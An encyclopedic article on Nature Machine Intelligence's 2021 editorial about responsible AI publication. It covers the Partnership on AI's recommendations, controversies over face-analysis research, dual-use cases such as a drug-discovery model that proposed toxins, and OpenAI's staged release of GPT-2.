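# "How to be responsible in AI publication", the 2021 editorial of Nature Machine Intelligence

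## What the editorial announced and what prompted it

"How to be responsible in AI publication" is a 2021 editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (volume 3, page 367) about publishing AI research that others could put to harmful use. The editors cited a white paper by the Partnership on AI and announced that they would ask for an ethics statement with some submissions. The rule applied to research on people, a much narrower field than research that could be misused.

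Springer Nature launched *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019 as a monthly journal covering machine learning, robotics and AI. Some of the machine learning researchers it was meant for objected to its closed access, and some boycotted it. The Partnership on AI is a San Francisco organisation through which technology companies, universities and civil society groups work on shared questions about AI. Its white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, came out on 6 May 2021 and contains six recommendations for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals.

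This account of the editorial relies on what other authors have written about it, not on its own text. The main source is a comment by Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* itself published in December 2022. They write that the journal would ask for an ethical statement when research involves "the identification of individuals and related sensitive data". They add that the journal acknowledged that nobody can completely separate the effects of AI research on society from the way researchers carried it out.

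A box in the same comment lists the ethics review practices of several conferences and journals, and the rule is worded differently there. In that version, the journal asks for "ethical and societal impact statements" when a paper involves identifying or detecting individuals or groups of people. The rule also covers data on their behaviour and their social and economic circumstances.

The box's wording is broader. It refers to detection, which includes more than identification does, since a program that counts pedestrians in a street scene detects humans without identifying anyone. It also covers groups as well as individuals, so a model that estimates the income of whole neighbourhoods would need a statement, while under the other wording its authors could argue that they had singled no one out. The required statement is broader too. An author could fill an "ethical statement" with consent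 and data protection, but a statement of societal impact has to address what happens after publication. Srikumar and colleagues do not comment on the difference. Perhaps the narrower wording paraphrases the 2021 announcement and the box, which is in the present tense, describes the journal's practice in late 2022, but this is a guess.

The comment is not an independent account of the editorial or the white paper, nor is the editorial independent support for the white paper. Madhulika Srikumar, Rebecca Finlay and Hudson Hongo worked at the Partnership on AI when they wrote the comment, and Rosie Campbell, by then at OpenAI, had led the white paper project. The white paper's acknowledgments list eight of the comment's eleven authors. They also list Liesbeth Venema, the editor-in-chief of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, among the people who made significant contributions, although the Partnership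 on AI warns against reading the text as the view of any one member. Still, there is little reason to doubt the basic facts, since the journal itself published the description of its rule.

### Dual use, downstream consequences and publication norms

Research or technology has *dual use* if it serves beneficial ends but someone could also use it to cause harm. The life sciences have a developed version of the idea. The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, covers biological and biomedical work that scientists undertake for its benefits but that could cause harm through malicious use or accidental release. The Partnership on AI applies the term to AI in general because AI has both beneficial and harmful applications. Used this broadly, the term covers almost everything in the field, so an editor cannot rely on it alone to decide which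 papers to worry about.

*Downstream consequences* are the effects of research on society after publication. They include accidents, unintended effects and malicious use. For example, if a company builds a hiring program in good faith and the program turns out to disadvantage women, that is a downstream consequence of the research behind it.

*Publication norms* are a field's shared expectations about what its members publish, when, in what form and to whom. The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* gives an example from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker before telling the public. This norm works poorly for AI. If a researcher discovers a way to make convincing fake video, the weakness is in human eyesight, so there is no company to notify.

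In an appendix to the white paper, the Partnership tries to distinguish downstream consequences from two older concerns that people often confuse them with, research integrity and research ethics. Research integrity means honest and transparent reporting, which includes not inventing data, disclosing conflicts of interest, and giving enough detail for others to reproduce the result. Research ethics usually refers to how researchers carry out the work, including the welfare of participants, the secure handling of personal data and, in AI, the treatment of the workers who label the data.

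Researchers could build a program that guesses from a photograph whether someone has a criminal record, report its accuracy honestly, and have signed consent for every photograph. A police force could then buy the program and use it to decide whom to stop. The consequences could be awful even though the researchers would have met the demands of research integrity and protected their participants.

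In the United States, institutional review boards do little about this last kind of harm because, as the Partnership explains, they generally consider risks to research participants and not to the wider public. The rules also contain exemptions for second-hand data, which many machine learning researchers use to train their systems, and do not apply to much privately funded research. Srikumar and colleagues add that the boards' responsibilities do not cover the welfare of data workers or of people who are described in a study's data but never took part in it.

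The Partnership acknowledges that its categories overlap. Pressure to publish quickly, for instance, exhausts researchers, lowers the quality of papers and leaves authors less time to think about consequences. Its terms were not yet standard, and other authors define the categories differently.

### Faces, criminality and the letter to Springer

Disputes in the preceding years, many of them over papers about human faces, help explain why a white paper about risk in general led to a rule about identifying people.

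The white paper mentions research that claimed to predict sexual orientation from facial images. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell responded in 2018 with the essay "Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?" If they only expose stereotypes, the research is scientifically unsound regardless of how it is used. The white paper also mentions the prediction of "trustworthiness" from faces. In a September 2020 headline, Vice accused an AI paper in a major journal of dabbling in phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

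In May 2020 Harrisburg University announced in a press release that Springer would soon publish a paper by its researchers, "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing". The system could supposedly tell from a face whether someone was a criminal. Hao reported in *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* that the paper was due to appear in a Springer Nature book series on computational science.

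In June the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter to Springer. VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures* reported that more than 1,000 people had signed it. The signatories asked Springer to rescind the offer of publication, condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and acknowledge its part in encouraging such work. They also asked all other publishers to refuse similar studies.

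The signatories argued that criminal justice data record what police and courts did, and cited studies showing that both treat people of colour more harshly. The label "criminal" is therefore biased before training begins. A larger network or sample would not help, because the program would only learn the biased label more accurately. In a passage that appears in Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality*, the signatories also wrote that circulation by a publisher like Springer would be a step towards legitimising and applying "repeatedly debunked, socially harmful research".

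Springer replied that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference and its proceedings, and had been rejected. By Springer's account, ordinary review had worked, and the signatories were protesting against an offer to publish that it had never made. The Partnership nonetheless treats the affair as a warning to publishers about their reputations. That seems fair, since a university press release was enough to lead a thousand people to sign a protest against Springer.

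Later in 2020 *Nature*, from the same publisher, ran a series of features on facial recognition. The accompanying editorial, *Facial-recognition research needs an ethical reckoning*, endorsed the worries of researchers who knew their work lets others identify and target people on an unprecedented scale. *Nature* also surveyed 480 researchers in facial recognition, computer vision and AI. According to Biometric Update's *Ban public real time face biometrics 4 in 10 researchers say*, 71 percent thought biometric research on vulnerable populations was or might be unethical, while roughly one in four accepted it as long as participants consented.

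These disputes probably led to the journal's rule, but this is an inference, as neither the Partnership nor Srikumar and colleagues say so. In the white paper that the editorial cited, the Partnership traces many recent controversies to research on "the identification, classification, or prediction of human characteristics or socio-economic behaviors", and the wording in Srikumar and colleagues' box is close to that phrase. The journal's editor-in-chief had contributed to the white paper, and the journal belongs to the group that the open letter had criticised.

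### How far a rule about people reaches

Suppose the journal receives a paper presenting a classifier that infers sexual orientation from portraits. Strictly speaking, the classifier doesn't identify anyone, since it outputs a trait and not a name. But it attaches sensitive data to individuals and sorts people into groups, so the paper would probably fall under either wording of the rule.

Another paper presents a program that writes fluent text, like GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. A propagandist could use such a program to produce misinformation in bulk. The paper's authors have not identified or detected anyone, though, and the propaganda would harm future readers, who are not in the data. An editor might invoke the rule because the training text contains personal details, but the resulting statement would be about privacy and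 would not mention the propaganda.

The last paper presents a program that proposes new drug molecules. It learns from chemical structures and toxicity measurements, and a chemist with bad intentions could use it to find poisons instead of avoiding them. The work involves no human data, so neither wording covers it.

Only the face classifier clearly falls under the rule, which covers papers that study people. Most malicious use targets people, but a paper can contribute to it without containing any facts about people. The wider wording also covers harmless work, such as the pedestrian counter.

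An advantage of the narrow scope is that an editor can usually tell from an abstract whether a paper is about identifying people. To decide whether a text generator will help propagandists, the editor would have to predict how people will use it and how much they could have done without it. The face classifier requires much less prediction, because the use its authors describe is already the worrying one.

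### What Springer Nature asks of authors in 2026

The publisher now has group-wide policies that address some of the same issues. They do not mention the 2021 ethics statement, so it is unclear from them whether *Nature Machine Intelligence* still asks for it in its original form.

Under Springer Nature's *Editorial policies*, as they stood in August 2026, authors who use clinical, biomedical or biometric data from human participants must certify that those people gave explicit consent. The policies also require more generally that the benefits of publication to the research community, society or public health outweigh any risks. The passage on AI covers how authors, reviewers and editors use AI tools in their own work, not the risks of research on AI.

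The publisher's *Editorial Principles and Guidance* on content that may harm human population groups applies much more directly to the disputes over faces. Authors who sort people by race, sex, sexual orientation, religion, disability or similar attributes should explain how they did so, define and justify the categories, and say whether they controlled for confounding factors such as income. They should also consider how others might misuse the findings and present them so as to reduce that risk. The guidance is firmest on sex, gender and sexual orientation. If someone could use a study to undermine people's dignity or rights on those grounds, the submitted article must show that its authors considered the risk and ways to mitigate it. In effect, a paper like the sexual orientation classifier would have to include an impact statement.

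The guidance also lets editors do more than request a statement. They may ask for changes and, in severe cases, refuse or retract a paper, even if an ethics committee approved the research. One ground is that content "could reasonably be perceived to undermine" the rights and dignity of a group. This criterion leaves a lot to the editor's judgement and is in tension with the guidance's opening commitment to inquiry without fear of censorship. The guidance acknowledges the conflict, calling knowledge a public good but adding that considerations of harm can occasionally come first.

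The policy relevant to the molecule generator is *Dual Use Research of Concern*, from the group's Springer imprint. It covers manuscripts with information that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, safety or security, among other things, if the threat is significant, and it names biosecurity, nuclear and chemical threats. Editors may seek expert advice or send a manuscript to a separate peer review of its dual-use risk, and they decline publication if the risk outweighs the benefit. Springer expects to decline papers that are otherwise fit to publish "only very rarely", since openness also helps society notice threats and defend against them.

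The text generator fits Springer's policy least well. The policy applies only to information that can be directly misapplied, and someone would usually have to take several more steps to use a paper on a better way to train language models in a propaganda campaign. Springer's list of threats is not exhaustive, though, and an editor could stretch "safety or security" to cover mass-produced misinformation.

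## The white paper's case for reviewing risk before publication

In its 2021 white paper, the Partnership on AI argues that researchers, journals and conferences should consider a paper's possible harms before publishing it. It reasons that people can misuse AI research, that researchers know their own work best, and that journals and conferences control rewards researchers want. The Partnership also lists objections to its proposals and answers some better than others.

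### The premises and their objections

The first premise, that AI research is dual-use, is hard to dispute. A technique that swaps actors' faces in a film can also put someone in a fake video without their consent. Biologists and computer security researchers have procedures for publishing risky work, but AI researchers have had less time to develop them because their field advanced so quickly. Some researchers the Partnership consulted thought the consequences of their work were not their concern. The Partnership replies that researchers have moral obligations like other members of society, and that funders pay for AI research because of its expected effects. The second reply is better, since a scientist who promises benefits to win a grant can't easily deny responsibility for the harms.

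Reviewing risks before publication doesn't mean that research should be held back. Much useful technology came from basic research with no obvious application, and reviewers might reject harmless work by mistake. The Partnership largely accepts these points. It thinks the responsible choice for most papers is to publish as widely as possible, so that others can find and reduce the harms, and it would reserve redaction and delay for rare cases. It also admits that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is withholding code for safety or to protect a product. In *Protein design meets biosecurity* (2024), the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church express a similar worry about their own field. They want funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage scientists from using biosecurity as an excuse not to share new methods.

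The second premise is only partly right. Authors know what their method does and what it costs to run, but they may know little about fraud, propaganda or weapons. The Partnership concedes that predicting indirect effects takes expertise from many fields. Authors may also keep quiet about risks because they fear rejection, a public backlash, or a long review during which a rival publishes first. The Partnership responds that journals should never judge a paper's danger only by the risks its authors list, and should reward authors who list them thoroughly. This weakens the motive to hide risks but does not remove it, because mentioning a serious risk may alert an editor who would otherwise have missed it.

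A paper that discusses misuse in detail could give attackers ideas. This is an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The Partnership suggests that authors could give reviewers the full discussion and publish a redacted one, but this would also keep the full version from researchers who might have built defences.

As for the third premise, publication in journals and at conferences brings jobs, tenure, grants and prestige, so authors will usually discuss consequences if an editor insists. But AI researchers also release preprints, blog posts and code without asking any editor, and the Partnership can only encourage them to discuss consequences there. Rejecting a paper that is already online does little more than deny it the journal's approval.

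Reviewers are also overworked, and researchers gain more from writing papers than from reviewing them. The Partnership proposes a database of AI researchers, ethicists and other experts whom journals could consult. This is its weakest reply, because a database would help editors find reviewers but would not give those reviewers more time. The Partnership also doubts that all of them could afford to work unpaid.

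Review could also give people a false sense of security. The Partnership accepts that no process will catch every risk, and that an overlooked risk may be more dangerous once authors and reviewers believe they have covered everything. It therefore wants people to keep thinking about consequences throughout a project instead of relying on a single check at submission.

### The six recommendations

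The Partnership's first two recommendations are for individual researchers. The first is to state in their papers what the work contributes, why they did it, what its downstream consequences might be, and how much computing power it took. The computing figure helps others reproduce the work, estimate its environmental impact, and judge what resources an attacker would need to build something similar. The second recommendation is to regularly discuss consequences with colleagues, for example in seminars.

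The white paper recommends that research leaders, such as lab heads and managers, review possible consequences early, while a team can still change its plans. It suggests an exercise in which some participants think of ways to misuse a project and others think of countermeasures. Leaders should also commend people who point out harms, because they may otherwise expect to be punished.

The white paper recommends that peer reviewers for journals and conferences consider how authors have engaged with the consequences of their research, and that a separate process judge the risk itself. These recommendations go much further than the ethics statement that *Nature Machine Intelligence* announced for research on people.

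### Matching the discussion to the contribution

Every paper that improves facial recognition adds to the risk of surveillance. If every author explained this at length, the statements would be much the same and few people would read them. The Partnership therefore asks authors to focus on the capability their own paper adds, cite other work for the general risks, and keep the length of the discussion proportional to the size of the contribution.

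If a paper raises a facial recognition system's accuracy from 98.1 to 98.3 percent, a sentence and a citation about its risks would probably be enough. A paper that makes recognition work at ten times the previous distance should include a discussion of who could now be watched without noticing.

Reviewers should also expect more from work close to a high-stakes application. The Partnership's example of distant work is a new form of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training. It could end up in almost any product, so researchers can say little specific about its risks. A program that predicts people's social or economic behaviour has far fewer uses, and many of them could do serious harm.

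The Partnership sees two problems with this rule. Authors might play down their contribution to avoid the extra work, although the need to impress reviewers discourages this. A small contribution can also have large effects, for instance if a slight improvement makes a harmful application practical. If the harms are already well known, the Partnership sees little point in making authors list them again, and would send the paper to the separate risk review.

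### Separating peer review from risk review

Under the Partnership's proposal, peer reviewers judge how well a paper discusses the consequences of the work, much as they judge whether it deals with earlier literature. They mark a paper down if the discussion is careless, but not because the consequences it describes are frightening. They do not decide whether the work is too dangerous to publish.

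A group of experts from several disciplines makes that decision. They review papers that otherwise deserve acceptance but that someone has flagged as a significant risk. They first look for a way to publish the work in some form, and withholding it altogether is the last resort. They might propose redacting parts of the paper, releasing weaker versions of a system before the full one, or giving the code only to people they have vetted.

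Suppose two teams submit equally good programs for imitating voices. One team carefully describes how fraudsters could use its program, and the other doesn't mention fraud. Peer reviewers should praise the first team's discussion and criticise the second team for omitting one, while risk reviewers should treat the programs as equally dangerous. If the same people did both jobs, they might easily penalise the first team for describing the risk.

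The Partnership leaves each journal or conference to work out who should notice risks and flag papers. AI researchers also did not agree on what counts as risky. The Partnership suggests that they could develop risk levels, like the biosafety levels for laboratories, with more scrutiny for techniques that make an activity much easier to scale up or that let a machine impersonate people.

### The bird flu papers

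The Partnership also encourages the field to consider an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The US government set up the board after the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001 to advise on biological research that others could misuse. The board's best-known case gives reason to doubt whether it is a good model.

By December 2011 two teams had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a model of human infection. On 20 December the board recommended that the teams publish without the details of the mutations. A month later, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary two-month pause in such work, according to The Scientist's *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*. The government asked for a second look at the papers at the end of February, according to The Scientist's *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*. In late March the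 board considered revised manuscripts. It unanimously supported publishing one in full, and supported publishing the other by 12 votes to 6. Richards, in *Flu Review Criticized*, reported that one of the board's members, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, then criticised the process in a letter to the National Institutes of Health.

The Partnership points out that the board changed its mind, so nobody found out whether its first recommendation would have been followed. It also notes that the board is American, while the field is international.

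Redaction also had a legal problem, which *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) traces to a Reagan-era directive. Under that directive, fundamental research was either open or classified unless the government invoked export controls. Classifying the flu papers was impractical because the teams had done the work in the open. Editors faced with similar papers have almost always published them in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety and security.

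Journals had tried to compromise before. *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, in The Scientist, reports that 32 editors urged their colleagues to remove dangerous information from manuscripts while leaving enough detail for others to verify the results. Editors can't do both if others need the dangerous information to verify the results.

### What machine learning researchers thought

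Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 59 percent agreed (20 percent strongly and 39 percent somewhat) that machine learning institutions should practise pre-publication review, which the question described as a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing.

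The question was about firms, governments and universities, so the result supports review inside laboratories more directly than review by journals. Respondents also answered before NeurIPS first asked for impact statements, when few could have had much experience of such a system. They were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, though Zhang and colleagues found no worrying sign of response bias overall.

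The survey also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each person saw three of seven items, so at most about 225 people rated any one item. Eighty-four percent said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. Compulsory sharing of code and training data also had less support than compulsory sharing of methods and results. Restricting access to code or models, as the white paper suggests for risky work, would therefore offend fewer researchers than cutting the methods out of a paper.

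### A drug discovery program that proposed poisons

In March 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a paper by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins that put the journal in this position. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for drugs. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, they tested whether their software could propose toxic molecules instead of medicines. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software produced 40,000 candidates overnight, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be even more toxic.

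The authors disclosed that they had done this and roughly how, but withheld the new molecules. Ekins writes in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the journal and its reviewers asked them to redact many more details, even though the data and software were widely available. The authors did not make or test any molecules, or check whether anyone could manufacture the new ones. After publication, people emailed to ask for the molecules, which Ekins says the company would never share.

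The journal's rule about research on people would not have covered this paper, but its editors did something close to what the Partnership recommends. One of the two named reviewers was an expert in computer-aided drug design. The other, Carina Prunkl, worked on the ethics of AI and had given feedback on the white paper. Two authors were specialists in weapons and security. Ekins describes several rounds of comments over many months, and a struggle to give enough information without being vague. The journal then mistakenly published the paper early, before the authors could prepare for the press.

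Outside experts disagreed about what the experiment had shown. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that the researchers were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, objected that what looks possible in theory has often failed in practice, and thought new regulation might be premature. The researchers could have answered her only by going further, which Wolpe thought they should not do. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already has enough such weapons.

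The authors proposed checking users' credentials before giving them access to models, data or code that they could easily misuse. They also suggested offering such software through an online interface, where its owner can limit what users ask for. Hendrix, in *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons*, adds that they wanted more ethics training for students and a code of conduct for companies. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) discussed the subject again that July in *A teachable moment for dual-use*, a letter to the same journal. In August, Lentzos and Ekins spoke with Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) about why governments should act earlier, in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*.

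### Journal policy for biological AI since 2025

In October 2025 *Science* tried a more formal version of restricted access. A team led by Microsoft had found that AI tools for designing proteins could get around the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders, and had kept the finding confidential until companies had widely adopted a fix. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), reported that *Science* rejected the first manuscript because it was too vague for others to reproduce the study.

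Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement that *Science* then accepted. The paper is public, but a biosecurity nonprofit holds the sensitive data and code, sorted into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements that include confidentiality terms. The team also allowed for the material to be declassified if the risk subsides, and gave the nonprofit an endowment to run the scheme. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed such a system before. The scheme deals with the problem that made redaction fail in the flu case, because qualified researchers can still check the work. However, few academic authors could pay for it.

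The same project also gave some evidence about expert risk review, which James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA synthesis company, described at an April 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk. The most cautious tended to have the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds protein models, had a better experience. His company asked experts to focus on concrete, immediate risks, and they reached agreement fairly easily. These are two anecdotes about different products, but they suggest that a journal should tell its risk reviewers exactly what to assess.

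Workshop participants also discussed how a rule of proportionality could miss many small advances that are each harmless but may add up to a dangerous capability without any of them triggering a review. One participant pointed out that a journal can reconsider a decision to withhold something but cannot take back an open release. This favours caution when reviewers are unsure, though delay also does harm if the work would help people build defences.

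Journals still lack a common standard. In May 2025 the White House rescinded the year-old US policy on dual-use biological research and ordered a replacement. That September the World Health Organization met with major publishers, editors and a preprint publisher. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* records that they already used author declarations and expert review but defined dual-use research differently. Its conclusions call for more consistent assessment, more expertise in emerging fields and better handling of sensitive data and code.

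Journal policies don't affect developers who never submit to a journal. At the National Academies workshop, the computational biologist Anthony Gitter said that many people who build biological AI tools don't care about publications and just post their models online. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) therefore propose weighing risks and benefits before anyone builds a model. They think this is feasible because most developers of such models are academics, whose funders and universities could require a review at the start.

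## Staged release and the test case of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI released in stages GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. Over nine months, the lab published four versions, from the smallest to the largest, while a few research partners studied the larger ones before their release. According to OpenAI's timeline, it began working with the Partnership on AI on publication norms in June of that year. That project led to the Partnership's white paper, which mentions releasing weaker versions first as one remedy for risky papers.

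### Staged, timed and evented release

In a *staged release*, a developer publishes weaker versions of a system first and stronger ones later, and watches for misuse in between. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists several alternatives. A *timed release* happens on a date the developer sets in advance, which gives others time to prepare. In an *evented release*, the developer waits for an outside event, such as another team publishing the same technology. A developer can also hold a system back and reconsider every couple of months. "Delayed release" could describe any of these, and the paper doesn't treat it as a separate type.

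Vetted access limits who can get a system, regardless of when it is released. The developer might judge each request individually, or audit whole organisations and approve them to receive material up to a certain level of risk.

Suppose a team has built a program that clones voices. The team could announce a timed release for 1 September, so that banks can spend the summer changing how they verify callers. An evented release would wait until a rival published something similar. A staged release would start with a version that still sounds slightly robotic, and the team would see what people did with it. Or the team could vet a few bank fraud departments and give them the full program straight away.

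Staged release is the only one of these methods that lets a team see how the public uses the program before the strongest version is out. It requires a weaker version worth publishing, but that is easy with language models, which developers often train in several sizes anyway. Developers can also combine the methods. They can release each stage on a set date or after a certain event, and give vetted users the full system while everyone else has a weaker one.

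A staged release starts small because a developer can widen access to a technology but generally can't narrow it again. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the *access ratchet*.

### Four versions in nine months

Before GPT-2, AI researchers had already discussed withholding some of their work. In 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on threats such as faked speech and drone attacks. They suggested that researchers in especially worrying areas might assess risks before publishing and restrict access to some results. The same year, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement.

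That announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), appeared on 14 February. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. On topics that appeared often in this data, like Brexit or Miley Cyrus, it produced reasonable text about half the time. It did worse on technical subjects, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the full model, training code and dataset, and released a technical paper and a much smaller model.

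The small model had 124 million parameters, about 8 percent as many as the full model. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Starting in May, it also shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security. OpenAI's earliest posts list slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions.

OpenAI's later accounts suggest that it planned a staged release of GPT-2 from the start. In November, it wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan". According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), however, the lab adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it revised its decision to withhold the model. OpenAI's February text supports the magazine's account. In it, OpenAI called its decision "an experiment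 in responsible disclosure" and promised to discuss it again in six months, but did not mention stages or say that larger versions would follow.

The difference matters if GPT-2 is to serve as a test of staged release. OpenAI explained its reasons as it went along, whereas a plan from February could have stated in advance what evidence would justify each step or stop the process. In May, OpenAI listed the factors it had considered but gave no thresholds for them. The factors included how easily people could use each model size to write coherent text, how soon others might replicate the model, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses.

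### The evidence behind the decisions

Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's output. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. This was reasonable because anyone could already use the 774-million version, but comparing each version only with the previous one can hide how much credibility has risen overall. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than the 774-million version, but 0.84 points higher than the 355-million one.

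The scores also don't reflect how many attempts or how much editing it took to produce a convincing text, which would matter to someone who wanted thousands of them. In an earlier Cornell test, 72 percent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, but a person had first picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and found that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could do the same, without providing evidence that any of them wanted to.

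OpenAI also looked for actual misuse. It found people discussing GPT-2 as an aid to spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had used it that way. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

Detection was the main hope for a defence. OpenAI built a program that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, and judged that this was too low for the program to work alone. The reason is that most texts are not synthetic. Suppose a website receives 10,000 texts and 1 percent of them, or 100, come from a machine. A detector with an error rate of 5 percent in both directions catches 95 of the 100, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 human texts. The share of flagged texts that are synthetic is

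95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 percent.

OpenAI's detector caught 95 percent of synthetic texts. Assuming that it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human texts, and that 1 percent of all texts were synthetic, a moderator who deleted every flagged text would be deleting human writing about five times out of six. In August OpenAI had estimated that a practical detector would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent. With error rates of 0.1 percent and the same share of synthetic texts, about 91 percent of the flagged texts would be synthetic.

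The lack of known misuse does not show that the delay prevented any. Showing that would require knowing what people would have done with the full model in February. Propagandists may not have wanted it, because its text wandered off topic and human writers were cheap. Some may have used a smaller version without anyone noticing, since detection was so hard. Or the delay may have worked. OpenAI would have seen much the same evidence in all three cases. The public also had only the smaller versions for most of the period, and the lack of known misuse of those is weak evidence about how people would have used the full model.

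The monitoring was more useful for deciding what to do next. If many spammers had used the 355-million-parameter version, OpenAI would have had a good reason to stop there. It wrote in August that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan.

### The responses and the replication objection

Opinion was divided from the start. In February, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. In August, when OpenAI published a report on its experience, MIT Technology Review asked several people for their views. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, called the staged release "a useful experiment" that had brought researchers together to debate publication. He was himself involved, since OpenAI belonged to the Partnership and he had co-written the 2018 report on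 malicious use. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but doubted that it warranted "all the fanfare". His own institute had adopted a staged release for Grover, a model that writes fake news articles.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that the staged release had achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a precedent. Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended it mainly as a precedent. He argued that if researchers ever build AI with general human-level abilities, they will need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody has to create them. This defence does not depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous, and it is hard to refute because almost any outcome provides an example.

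Vanya Cohen, who had just finished a master's degree at Brown University, made the most damaging criticism. He and Aaron Gokaslan had built their own full-size GPT-2 there and put it online. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had reproduced many of the original results, using cloud computing valued at about $50,000. They argued that if two students could do it, a great many others could too, and that withholding the model only kept it from people working on defences.

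The replication was easier for them than it would have been for most criminals, because they adapted Grover's published code and Google provided the computing power. Their copy appeared about six months after OpenAI's February announcement, which is compatible with what OpenAI said it wanted. OpenAI had acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and its aim was to limit how many would do so at first and gain time for discussion.

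By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it still knew of no public release at full size. It is unclear whether the groups withheld their models to follow OpenAI's example or for commercial reasons.

The objection is much stronger for the last stage. Once the Brown model was online, withholding the original for another couple of months did very little for security, and by November other developers had released even larger models. OpenAI said it carried on to give researchers a test case of a complete staged release.

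The case for withholding a model because it is expensive to copy also weakens with time. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who can now train a model that beats GPT-2 on a set of standard tests in about three hours for $73. Training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. The cost has fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, so withholding a model on these grounds delays copying by a few years at most.

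Cohen's other point, that defenders needed the model, is partly right. OpenAI found that training a detector on the output of larger models made it more accurate. But in May it had published about 250,000 samples from each size of GPT-2, including the full model, under each of several settings, so researchers could train detectors without having the model. They could not, however, retrain the model on new material, as a propagandist might, and test whether their detectors still worked.

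### When publication helps defenders more

Much of this argument came from computer security's norms for publishing software flaws. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the same reasoning holds for AI. They compared how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps those who want to stop them.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and on whether they can use what they read. It therefore helps most when they can apply a result but could not have produced it, a middle range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A new insight is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it, while code helps less skilled programmers and a trained model helps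 those who can't afford the training.

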